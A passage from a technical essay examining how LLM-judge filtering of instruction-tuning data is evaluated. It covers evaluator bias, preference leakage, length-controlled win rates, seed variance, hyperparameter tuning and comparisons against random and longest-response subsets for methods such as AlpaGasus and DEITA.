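Pairs just below the cutoff, like the 30,000 or so that AlpaGasus rejected at 4.0, are especially worth checking. A developer could mix 100 pairs that scored 4.0 with 100 that scored 4.5 and have someone grade all 200 without seeing the scores. At the pace of the experts in *CoachLM*, this would take one person a little over four days. If the two groups turn out equally good, the half-point difference doesn't separate good pairs from poor ones, and the developer should change the prompt or the judge before training on the filtered set.

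## Choosing an evaluation that does not share the judge's preferences

Even an accurate judge can produce a misleading result if the evaluator shares its preferences, such as favoring long answers.

Write U for how useful a model's answers are and F for how strongly they show some feature, such as bullet points. If the evaluator's score is roughly U + βF, the filtered model's measured gain over the random control is

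ΔE = ΔU + β·ΔF

Filtering with a judge that rewards the feature raises F. If the evaluator also rewards it, β is positive, and the measured gain can be well above zero even when ΔU is zero. Adding a random control doesn't help, because the same evaluator grades both models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a critique of model-based evaluation in search, calls this problem circularity and recommends human annotators as a safeguard.

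AlpaGasus's results may partly reflect preferences shared by its judge and its main evaluator, since both came from OpenAI. People also saw the gain over the full-data model in its human study, but that study left out the control model trained on randomly selected data, and people can share a model's biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports that the benchmark's developers originally did not correct for length or style because people showed similar biases in their data.

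### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related bias, which arises when the model that writes the training data is related to the evaluator. They distinguish three relations:

- **Same model.** One model writes the training responses and later evaluates the trained model.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two models comes from fine-tuning the other, or from training on its outputs.
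- **Same family.** Both are versions of one line of models, such as GPT.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each responded to the same 30,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B were then fine-tuned on each model's responses. The three models that had written the responses then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs, using the 500 hard questions of the Arena-Hard benchmark and the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval.

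On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral model trained on its own responses to the one trained on Gemini's 55.1% of the time. Gemini preferred that same model only 36.8% of the time. The answers were identical, so the 18.3-point difference comes from the evaluators. To turn this into a score, Li and colleagues compare each model's win rate from its own writer with its average from both evaluators:

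½ × [(55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05] = 18.4%

When the two trained models are about equally good, this preference leakage score is close to the plain difference in percentage points.

| Writers and evaluators | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
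| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA mean only that the two evaluators gave nearly the same verdicts. This would also happen if they shared a preference, so the scores don't prove that the evaluators are unbiased.

To compare the three relations, the researchers used the Mistral models and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini.

| Relation between writer and evaluator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
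|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a Mistral model that had learned from the evaluator's responses wrote the data for a new Mistral model. Using the same model gives the largest average bias, but inheritance comes close and gives a larger bias on AlpacaEval. The order of these two could easily change, because the same-model score on Arena-Hard went from 28.7% to 38.7% when the team reworded the evaluation prompts. The lower scores for models that share only a family look more dependable.

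AlpaGasus's combination of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is most like the last row, where the bias was smallest, but the match is loose because the older models did the evaluating in that row.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. When shown two answers, the evaluators picked the one from the model they had taught only 30% to 52% of the time. But a small classifier trained on the answers identified, with 82.4% accuracy, which of the three writers had taught the model. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

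### From writing data to selecting it

A judge that filters data doesn't write any of it, so applying these results to filtering is an inference. The filtered set and the random control come from the same pool, so if one model wrote every response, both sets contain its style. The judge can only change how often each feature appears in the training set. I expect a stronger effect in a pool with several writers, where the judge can choose more responses from models related to it.

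The closest evidence is another experiment by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two existing responses. The researchers then trained Mistral on these choices with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the models wrote the responses. Choosing may therefore pass on some of a model's preferences, but much less than writing does. The training method also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to choosing alone.

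Two other results also support this. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass to a model through a judge's scores, though in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B on just 10 high-scoring answers raised the model's average score on one evaluator from 8.06 to about 8.85, and using 30 or 50 answers added almost nothing. Ten examples can't teach a model much about a subject, so it probably learned a way of answering that the evaluator scores highly.

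A direct test would need only two training runs. Two judges from different developers would filter the same pool with the same prompt and budget, and each would evaluate both trained models. If each judge favoured the model trained on its own selection, the leakage score would measure the effect of selection alone.

### What the length correction removes

The length-controlled win rate corrects for one shared preference. For an instruction x, its regression has the form

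P(win) = logistic(a + d(x) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s))

Here, a is the general difference between the two models, and d(x) adjusts for how hard the instruction is. ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. The correction drops the length term.

If a + d(x) is −0.2 for an instruction and the length term is +0.4, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so an apparent win becomes a loss.

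The length correction is useful but incomplete. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers moved its plain win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, and its corrected win rate between 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4's corrected win rate ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%. Some of that variation may reflect real quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But the variation is large compared with DEITA's lead over random selection, about three points on the plain win rate.

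The correction can also remove a real improvement. If filtering leads a model to include necessary detail, its answers will be both longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of the benefit to length.

Correcting win rates for response length does not remove a judge's preference for lists, a certain tone or a related model. When three evaluators graded the same five models, Mistral Large gave itself a corrected win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. All three still ranked the models in the same order. This agreement is reassuring for models with very different scores, but a model trained on filtered data and its random control may differ by only a point or two.

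### An evaluator from another developer

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that every model family it tested got extra support from its own family's evaluator. Familiarity may be one reason, since evaluators on average gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%.

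A judge model may score its own family higher without being biased. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's models gave their own family an average score of 79.94 and other families 70.94, but OpenAI's answers may have been better. DeepSeek's models showed no significant gap.

The evaluator should come from a different developer than the judge and, where possible, than the model that generated the pool. Using different developers doesn't guarantee independent preferences, because a model may have been trained on a competitor's outputs without its developer disclosing it.

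Models from different developers can also share preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five evaluators pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and one in plain prose. He measured the preference for markdown as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. He measured the preference for longer answers in the same way, using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other.

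| Evaluator | Preference for markdown | Preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Replacing Gemini with Claude would remove the preference for length but keep nearly all of the preference for markdown. Two people who judged 30 of the markdown pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time, so most of these evaluators favor formatting more than those readers did. The test set was small and custom-made, so the exact values may not carry over to other questions. Stripping the formatting from both answers before grading is easy, and if the filtered model's lead then disappears, formatting probably caused it.

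Changing the evaluator doesn't require any new training. *User as Code* (2026), a paper on a memory system for AI agents, first graded seven systems with Gemini, the same model that generated the answers. It then regraded every answer with Claude, in 7,700 calls, and the rankings held. A developer testing a filter can likewise regrade saved answers with a different model.

### Checkable answers and human readers

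Style doesn't affect the score when a program grades answers by running code or comparing a number with an answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes how training against a model's verdicts can reward plausible answers instead of correct ones. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on maths questions and more on writing. Any comparison should therefore include tests with fixed answers, though these can't measure whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible.

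For those qualities, people should compare answers from the filtered model and the random control, shown in shuffled order and without saying which model wrote which. They need enough prompts to detect a small difference. In DEITA's human comparison with random selection, the filtered model won 34 of 100 prompts and lost 23. If those are the true rates, a test would need about 370 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

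### Several training runs

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, so changing the seed gives a slightly different model from the same data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on standard language tests. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 3.6 points on COPA, a small reasoning test (a variance of 12.83), and under 0.3 points on QQP, a much larger test.

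*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran its selection method three times and got averages of 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69. The best competing method scored 40.54, more than a point below the worst of these runs. If both methods varied this much and each had three runs, a gap of less than about 0.75 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Several of AlpaGasus's benchmark gains over random selection are smaller than that.

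Single training runs are still common. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) trained each of its main models once and checked three seeds on only one dataset. Each run of the random control should also draw a new random subset, since one draw may be unusually good or bad.

### Settings tuned for each training set

Researchers usually train on every dataset with the same hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) and the number of passes through the data. This can make the comparison unfair, because the settings may suit one dataset better than another.

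Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, showed that the choice of training settings can reverse a conclusion about which dataset is better. They compared LIMA's 1,000 pairs with the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on each dataset under all 16 combinations of two learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, two batch sizes and two numbers of passes over the data. GPT-4o compared the resulting models on three test sets. They name five combinations that favour the Alpaca pairs and two that favour LIMA.

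Training settings could affect results more than the choice of data. Among models trained on the same LIMA pairs, one combination of settings beat another by 146 wins to 27 on the 180 Koala prompts. The best results came from 15 passes over the data, while most of the earlier studies listed for this model used three, so many published comparisons may be between undertrained models. At the best settings tried, the Alpaca pairs produced better results than the LIMA pairs, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. The study reports no repeated training runs, so chance could explain some of the reversals, and neither dataset was selected by a model judge.

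Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a similar reversal in pretraining, this time with three seeds. They trained a small model on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original was better at one learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for how one update changes the model's loss on held-out text:

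change in loss ≈ −η · (g_val · g) + ½η² · gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient from the training data, g_val is the gradient from the held-out text, and H describes the curvature of the held-out loss. At a very low learning rate, the first term dominates, so the better dataset is the one that moves the model in the more useful direction. At a higher rate, the squared term can outweigh that advantage.

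Both groups recommend comparing datasets at their best settings. In the notation used for the selection problem, with λ for the settings, each training set S should get the score

Q*(S) = max Q(S; λ), over all λ tried

The developer should give every training set the same number of tuning attempts, because the best of ten tends to beat the best of two. They should choose the settings using separate instructions and an evaluator unrelated to the judge, and save the test questions for the final comparison.

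The full test is practical at this scale. Trying six settings on each of the filtered, random and longest-response sets takes 18 runs, and training each set with three new seeds at its best settings takes nine more. At 14 minutes per run, the time AlpaGasus needed for its 9,000 pairs, all 27 would take a little over six hours, or longer if some settings use more passes. Before seeing any results, the developer should write down which comparison will decide whether filtering helped. A sensible rule is to count a gain only if the unrelated evaluator and the human readers both prefer the filtered model to the random control, and the tests with fixed answers show no loss.

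## Comparing the filtered set with random and longest-response subsets

Few published tests of AlpaGasus or DEITA meet that standard, and the most favorable results come from the methods' own developers. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), who had no filter of their own to promote, ran both methods on the same base model and pools, with random and longest-response subsets as controls.

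### An outside test of both filters

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on subsets of Alpaca (52,000 pairs), Dolly (15,000), a trimmed version of FLAN (88,000) and Evol-Instruct data (196,000). They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from each pool using four methods: AlpaGasus, DEITA, response length and Cherry. Cherry, which uses no judge, trains a model briefly on about 1,000 pairs, then selects the pairs whose responses that model still predicts poorly when given the instruction.

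The random control used three draws for each pool and budget. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared each filtered model's answers with answers taken at random from the control models, so the result didn't depend on a single draw. The win rates were length-controlled.

Only DEITA consistently beat models trained on random subsets. AlpaGasus, Cherry and the longest-response rule all did worse than random selection in some combinations of pool and budget. DEITA's lead also shrank by nearly 15% when the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, but a lead at one budget may not hold at another.

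Cherry is the clearest example, as it was the best method on Dolly with 5,000 pairs and the worst with 10,000. Part of this reversal could easily be chance. Any two sets of 10,000 pairs from Dolly share at least 5,000, and a random draw would share about 6,700 with Cherry's selection, so the models had mostly trained on the same data. Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts to save money. With 300 prompts, the win rate between two equally good models could be almost six percentage points above or below 50%.

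DEITA's consistency is therefore more informative than the size of its lead in any one test. Choosing long responses probably doesn't fully explain that consistency, because the longest-response rule wasn't as successful. But the comparison doesn't show which part of DEITA helped. Diddee and Ippolito also had to change the diversity filter's similarity threshold, because the default sometimes left too few pairs.

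### What all the methods reject

The "strict random" control draws only from pairs that none of the four methods had placed in its top 10,000. In most of the tests, models trained on these pairs did worse than all the others.

So the pairs these methods leave out have less training value, at least as a group. An ordinary random sample includes some of those pairs and still does nearly as well as most of the filters. One explanation is that a filter can detect many of the worst pairs but can't reliably pick out the best few thousand from the rest.

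The judges' scores can't fully explain this, because the strict control also excludes the longest responses and the ones Cherry selects. The control also can't match every selection size. If a method selects 10,000 of Dolly's 15,000 pairs, at most 5,000 remain for the control.

### Different tests favor different methods

Random selection had the lowest MMLU score on all four pools. This agrees with Chen and colleagues, who found that AlpaGasus scored 1.85 points higher than its random control on MMLU at the same model size. This gain is one of the few from the original paper that an outside group has reproduced.

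The advantage mostly disappeared when Diddee and Ippolito averaged over a wider set of multiple-choice tests, including school science, everyday reasoning and common misconceptions. On that average, random selection was competitive, especially at the larger budgets. A developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that filtering works, but might not bother with it after seeing the average.

The methods differed little on MMLU. With 1,000 pairs, AlpaGasus, Cherry and the longest-response rule scored between 34.3% and 35.4% across the four pools, a range of 1.1 points. Changing the learning rate and its schedule lowered AlpaGasus's score on Alpaca by 0.7 points, from 35.2% to 34.5%.

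A method's AlpacaEval win rate was a poor predictor of its IFEval accuracy at the smallest budget, and the two were almost negatively correlated at the largest. They should agree more closely, since both tests are meant to measure how well a model follows instructions. DEITA did well on both with 1,000 pairs. With 10,000, different methods did well on each test, so the choice of filter would depend on which test the developer trusted. Random selection was competitive on IFEval as well.

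The results differed on LLMBar, where models trained on the full pool always did better than those trained on the filtered or random subsets. LLMBar was built to test graders, but Diddee and Ippolito used it to check whether each fine-tuned model preferred the response that followed the instruction. They used only 100 items, and choosing between two answers is a different skill from writing one. Still, the result suggests that a smaller training set can weaken an ability that the other tests don't measure.

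### How far to trust the replication

Diddee and Ippolito chose their training settings by comparing their MMLU scores with published ones. The AlpaGasus score they tried to match, 36.93, is the one Chen and colleagues report for their random control. The filtered model scored 38.78. Even with the right score, the comparison would have been rough, because it compared models trained on 1,000 pairs with one trained on 9,000.

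The training settings may also have hidden some real differences. Each model was trained for three passes over its data, so a model with 1,000 pairs received only about 23 updates. Moon and colleagues later got their best results from 15 passes over sets of that size. Training examples were cut off at 512 tokens, which probably removed the endings of many of the longest responses in Evol-Instruct and put the longest-response control at a disadvantage.

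The study also had no people compare the answers, and it tested only one base model, LLaMA 7B. These limits make it weak evidence that filters *never* help, but they matter less for its main conclusion, that a gain on one pool, budget and test often fails to appear on another.

The researchers also looked for a way to choose a filter using less compute. They repeated the experiments with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. The IFEval results had no clear correlation with those from full fine-tuning, so the filter that scores best in a LoRA trial may be the wrong one for a full training run.

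### The thousand longest responses

Selecting by response length had already nearly matched DEITA's quality scorer on one of DEITA's own pools. Zhao and colleagues selected by length alone, taking the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses. They compared these with the 1,000 pairs that ChatGPT had rated highest for AlpaGasus, LIMA's 1,000 pairs, and the full Alpaca pool.

The longest-response and highest-rated subsets barely overlap. ChatGPT had given most of the longest responses 3.5 out of 5, one point below AlpaGasus's cutoff. If the scores measured training value well, the longest responses should have been poor training examples.

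Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set and had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 compare the models' answers to 1,030 instructions, in both orders. Both evaluators preferred the longest-response model to the AlpaGasus model. GPT-4 also preferred it to the LIMA model, by 46.3% to 28.3%, with the rest tied. The longest-response set also beat the full AlpaGasus selection of 9,000 pairs. On a 70,000-pair version of Evol-Instruct, the longest responses still beat the top-rated ones, but by less. The researchers suggest that Evol-Instruct contains better data, so good examples are easier to find using ChatGPT's scores.

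PaLM-2's agreement is valuable because PaLM-2 comes from a different company than the judge that chose AlpaGasus's data. The standard benchmarks are less decisive. The AlpacaEval win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo and are not corrected for length.

| Pool and base model | AlpacaEval, longest | AlpacaEval, AlpaGasus | MT-Bench, longest | MT-Bench, AlpaGasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 3.16% | 2.69% | 3.96 | 3.63 |
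| Alpaca, Llama-2-13B | 4.80% | 4.87% | 5.32 | 4.70 |
| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 7.13% | 4.91% | 5.80 | 6.06 |
| Evol-Instruct, Llama-2-7B | 4.09% | 4.32% | not compared | not compared |

The longest-response models win four of the seven comparisons and the AlpaGasus models three. Most of the AlpacaEval gaps are tiny, and only the Mistral gap looks large enough to take seriously. The gap for Alpaca on Llama-2-7B is about four extra wins in 805 prompts. The longest-response models wrote answers 1.6 to 2.4 times as long, which usually helps on AlpacaEval without length correction, but they still lost two of the four comparisons on that test.

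On factual and reasoning tests with fixed answers, Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% before fine-tuning. Training on Alpaca pairs added about one point whether the pairs were selected by ChatGPT's scores or by response length, so the scores gave no advantage over length. Training on LIMA raised the average to 55.9%.

In a smaller test, Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 random pairs and on the 1,000 shortest. Training on the longest gave better results both in PaLM-2's judgments and on MT-Bench. The model also took longer to fit the longest responses, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they contained more to learn.

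### Does the evaluator just like long answers?

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks on whether length bias explains these results, and some are much more convincing than others.

The comparison with LIMA is one of the better ones because the two models wrote answers of similar length without special prompting. GPT-4 still clearly preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest responses. That model's training responses were less than half as long as LIMA's, so longer training data can't explain the preference either.

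Another test equalized the lengths of answers from the Mistral models. Prompts told the AlpaGasus model to write several paragraphs and the longest-response model to use as few words as possible, which brought their averages to 143 and 158 tokens, respectively. Both evaluators still preferred the longest-response model. In a similar test against the model trained on all of Alpaca, the longest-response model won with slightly shorter answers, averaging 184 tokens against 197.

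In another check, the researchers prevented the Llama-2 models trained on AlpaGasus and the full pool from ending an answer before the 150th token. The evaluators still preferred the longest-response model. This result is harder to interpret because a model forced to keep writing after it has finished will probably add padding, which makes its answers worse as well as longer.

They also doubled the maximum answer length for their best model, which was trained on improved versions of the long responses. Its average answer grew by more than a third, and its win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. A higher limit affects only answers that had reached the old one, and a model still writing after 2,000 tokens may well be repeating itself, so this result doesn't show how GPT-4 judges ordinary long answers.

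People also preferred the longest-response model to the model trained on all of Alpaca, choosing it in 71.0% of 425 judgments on answers to 100 prompts. They were told to ignore length, though they may not have been able to do so completely. Like AlpaGasus's human study, the comparison leaves out the random control. It also omits the AlpaGasus model, so it can't show whether people would prefer the longest-response model to one trained on data filtered by ChatGPT's scores.

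Zhao and colleagues call their evidence conclusive. I think it rules out length bias as the full explanation for the longest responses' lead, but length bias could still explain a good part of it. When Diddee and Ippolito used length-controlled win rates and a random control, the longest responses no longer won consistently. The shorter training and 512-token limit in their study may be partly responsible, so it's unclear from the two studies how much of the advantage is real.

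A strong model may be more useful for rewriting responses than for rating pairs. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT criticize and rewrite the 1,000 long responses, the AlpacaEval win rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, and the answers became slightly shorter on average. Neither the longest-response rule nor ChatGPT's scores produced a gain that large on the same base model.

### Results on newer base models

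Llama-2 and the original LLaMA are old, and newer models may need different fine-tuning data. Most of the recent comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who have more reason to tune their own method well than to tune AlpaGasus or DEITA. Their random controls are more useful because a random draw requires little tuning.

Yang and colleagues, who propose rewriting low-scoring pairs, include the widest set of controls. They used the same five sources as Pang and colleagues, corrected GPT-4o-mini's ratings with DS², and tested each selection method with a budget of 54,888 pairs. The table gives the average over five benchmarks for Mistral and Llama and four for Qwen.

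| Selection method | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| Longest | 42.7 | 57.0 | 65.8 |
| AlpaGasus | 48.8 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| DEITA | 44.8 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| DEITA with corrected quality scores | 47.8 | 56.8 | 65.3 |
| DS² | 48.5 | 55.8 | 66.6 |

No method beats random selection on all three base models, and on Qwen random selection beats every other method in the table. But this was an unusually hard test for the filters. All the methods chose from 123,786 pairs with corrected scores of 0 to 2, because Yang and colleagues wanted to improve those pairs. The results show how well each method ranks pairs that a judge has already rated as poor. On the full pool, Pang and colleagues had found DS² up to 4.0 points ahead of random selection with Llama-3.1-8B.

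Several rows also differ from the methods' original designs. In the AlpaGasus row, 55,530 pairs tied for the top score and the researchers drew 54,888 of them at random, so the row tests one broad score level, not a fine ranking. DEITA's original quality scorer gave a 3 to the single-turn pairs, so it couldn't separate them. This may have been a setup problem, because DEITA's published code normally produces fractional scores. It is also unclear what the length rule measures. Yang and colleagues call it "completion length" but describe it as the length of the whole example, and a ranking by total length would favor long prompts with short answers.

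The length rule's poor result on Mistral comes almost entirely from MMLU, where the model scored 25.4%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. Without MMLU, the length rule averages 47.0 and random selection 47.2. The model may have lost the ability to answer in the expected format, which is a real failure but is weak evidence of the training data's general value.

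Each of these results comes from one training run, and the runs that Yang and colleagues repeated varied widely. Two Mistral models trained on the same 300,932 pairs with different seeds differed by about 15 points on MMLU and almost 4 points on the overall average. Most gaps in the table are smaller than that. The researchers also trained with LoRA, so the ranking might change with full fine-tuning, as it did on IFEval in Diddee and Ippolito's experiments.

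### Broad groups and fine rankings

The same experiments provide stronger evidence that judge scores can separate pairs into broad groups. Yang and colleagues trained each of three base models separately on the 131,247 pairs with corrected scores of 3 to 5 and on the 123,786 low-scoring pairs. Training on the high-scoring set gave better results by 4.6 points on Mistral, 4.2 on Llama and 2.8 on Qwen.

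Some of this difference may come from the kinds of data in each group, because the researchers had removed code, tables and other format-dependent examples from the low-scoring set only. The gain also varied by test. On Llama, the high-scoring set was 15 points better on the multilingual questions of TydiQA but 2.5 points worse on TruthfulQA. Even so, the result was similar on three base models, and it is consistent with the strict random control, in which pairs that every method rejected made poor training data.

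However, removing the low-scoring pairs didn't reliably improve on the full pool. The high-scoring set did better than the full pool on Mistral but 0.8 points worse on both Llama and Qwen. Low-scoring pairs may be worse on average and still add something useful to the rest.

As in AlpaGasus's Dolly experiment, a smaller set could also do better without being selected for high scores. Training on a random 54,888 of the low-scoring pairs beat training on all 123,786 by 1.7 to 2.9 points on every base model, perhaps because it involved fewer updates.

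Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, found the same effect in a more careful experiment. They trained each model with five seeds and selected 10,000 pairs from each of three pools: Alpaca with GPT-4 responses, WizardLM, and a collection of step-by-step reasoning examples. A random 10,000 pairs beat the full pool on all three pools for Qwen2.5-7B, but the full pool was better on all three for Llama-3-8B.

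The comparison doesn't include AlpaGasus or DEITA. The closest method it tests is SelectIT, which has language models assess the pairs and adjusts for the models' uncertainty. SelectIT did worse than random selection in all six combinations of pool and base model, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. Each score is an average over five runs, so this evidence is less noisy than any single row from Yang and colleagues.

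SelectIT looks much better in Han and Huang (2026), *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, where the main tests compare each method only with the full pool. With 10% of the data, it beat full-data training in all four combinations of pool and base model, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Two of the pools are nearly the same as those of Li and colleagues. The results don't strictly conflict, because the evaluators differ, but they show how easily a method can look successful when it isn't compared with a random subset.

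DEITA also beat full-data training in all four of Han and Huang's pairwise comparisons, with winning scores between 1.08 and 1.14, where 1 means an even result, but every other selection method scored higher. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, DEITA fell behind the full pool in three of four comparisons. One of those three results may be a mistake, because the full-data results for Llama and Mistral on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca are identical to two decimal places.

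Studies can also disagree about whether the same method beats random selection. Superfiltering uses GPT-2, a very small model, to estimate how much each instruction helps predict its response, and selects the pairs where the instruction helps least. Li and colleagues found that it beat random selection by 0.8 to 5.4 points in all six settings, but Yang and colleagues found that it trailed random selection by 0.5 to 2.7 points on all three of their base models. Yang and colleagues' pool contained only low-scoring pairs, which may explain the difference. If so, the method's value depends heavily on the pool, and developers would have to test it again on each new one.

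### Selecting for a known task

Diddee and Ippolito argue that selection makes more sense when the developer has a specific target, because no single test captures general instruction following. Later results partly support this view.

Han and Huang tested their own method on medical questions, using it to choose 30% of a medical dataset. The method selects examples that make related instructions easier for the model when they appear in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat random selection by between 7 and 20 points on three exams. But the comparison is suspect because the random subset scored only 45.67% on the medical part of MMLU, while the full dataset scored 71.33%. Training on a random third of the same data shouldn't normally lower a multiple-choice score that much. An unlucky run or a formatting problem could account for much of the gap, and the researchers don't report repeated draws.

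DataMaster has a model write a scoring rubric for each task. It beat random selection by 3.47 to 9.94 points in all 18 single-domain settings in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*. This is the strongest recent result for a method related to judge scoring, but it comes from the team that developed DataMaster.

*DataSense-Bench*, an October 2026 benchmark, gives less encouraging results. It had language-model agents select training data and averaged the results over three selections and three evaluation seeds. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, random selection scored 34.75%, and all six agents did better, but only by 0.35 to 1.78 points. On a second test, TBLite, the best of ten agents gained 0.99 points and two did worse than random.

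The agents also had trouble identifying their best selections. On BFCL, the average correlation between an agent's ranking of its chosen groups and the groups' actual performance ranged from −0.27 to 0.83 across agents. The agents could choose data in ways other than scoring each pair, so these results don't directly test a filter like AlpaGasus, but they show that even a strong model with a clear target can have trouble selecting data that performs much better than a random draw.

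### The gains side by side

The last column gives the method's lead over random selection in points, and is negative where random selection did better. "Ahead" and "mixed" describe comparisons where the direction is clearer than the size. The first two rows are the developers' own results.

| Study | Method | Base model | Pool | Budget | Evaluator | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
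| Chen and colleagues | AlpaGasus | LLaMA 7B | Alpaca | 9,229 | Four fixed-answer benchmarks | +0.15 to +1.87 |
| Liu and colleagues | DEITA | LLaMA 13B | DEITA's richer pool | 6,000 | MT-Bench | +0.62 |
| Diddee and Ippolito | AlpaGasus | LLaMA 7B | Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN, Evol-Instruct | 1,000 to 10,000 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Mixed |
| Diddee and Ippolito | DEITA | LLaMA 7B | Same four | 1,000 to 10,000 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Ahead, with a smaller lead at 10,000 than at 5,000 |
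| Diddee and Ippolito | Longest responses | LLaMA 7B | Same four | 1,000 to 10,000 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Mixed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Longest responses | Llama-2-7B | Alpaca, Evol-Instruct | 1,000 | PaLM-2, MT-Bench | Ahead |
| Yang and colleagues | AlpaGasus | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Low-scoring pairs only | 54,888 | Four or five benchmarks | +0.5, −2.4, −3.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | DEITA | Same three | Low-scoring pairs only | 54,888 | Four or five benchmarks | −3.5, +1.1, −1.0 |
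| Yang and colleagues | DS² | Same three | Low-scoring pairs only | 54,888 | Four or five benchmarks | +0.2, +1.1, −0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Longest examples | Same three | Low-scoring pairs only | 54,888 | Four or five benchmarks | −5.6, +2.3, −1.1 |
| Li and colleagues | SelectIT | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4 Alpaca, WizardLM, reasoning examples | 10,000 | Six benchmarks | −2.7 to −0.2 |

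## Measuring what the judge's biases do to the selected data

Models trained on two different sets can get the same average score and still have learned different things. If a judge scores long answers slightly higher and code slightly lower, the selected set will have a larger share of long answers and a smaller share of code than the pool. A stricter filter makes the difference larger.

### How a small preference grows

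Suppose the judge's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the developer keeps the share p of the pool with the highest scores. The average score of the selected pairs is then above the pool's average by

i(p) = φ(z) / p

standard deviations. Here z is the cutoff that leaves a share p above it, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. Animal breeders call i the selection intensity. AlpaGasus kept 17.75% of its pool, so z is about 0.92 and i is about 1.47. DEITA kept 2%, which gives an intensity of about 2.42.

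Now take a feature such as response length, and let r be its correlation with the score. If length and score are jointly normal, selection moves the average length by

shift = r · i(p)

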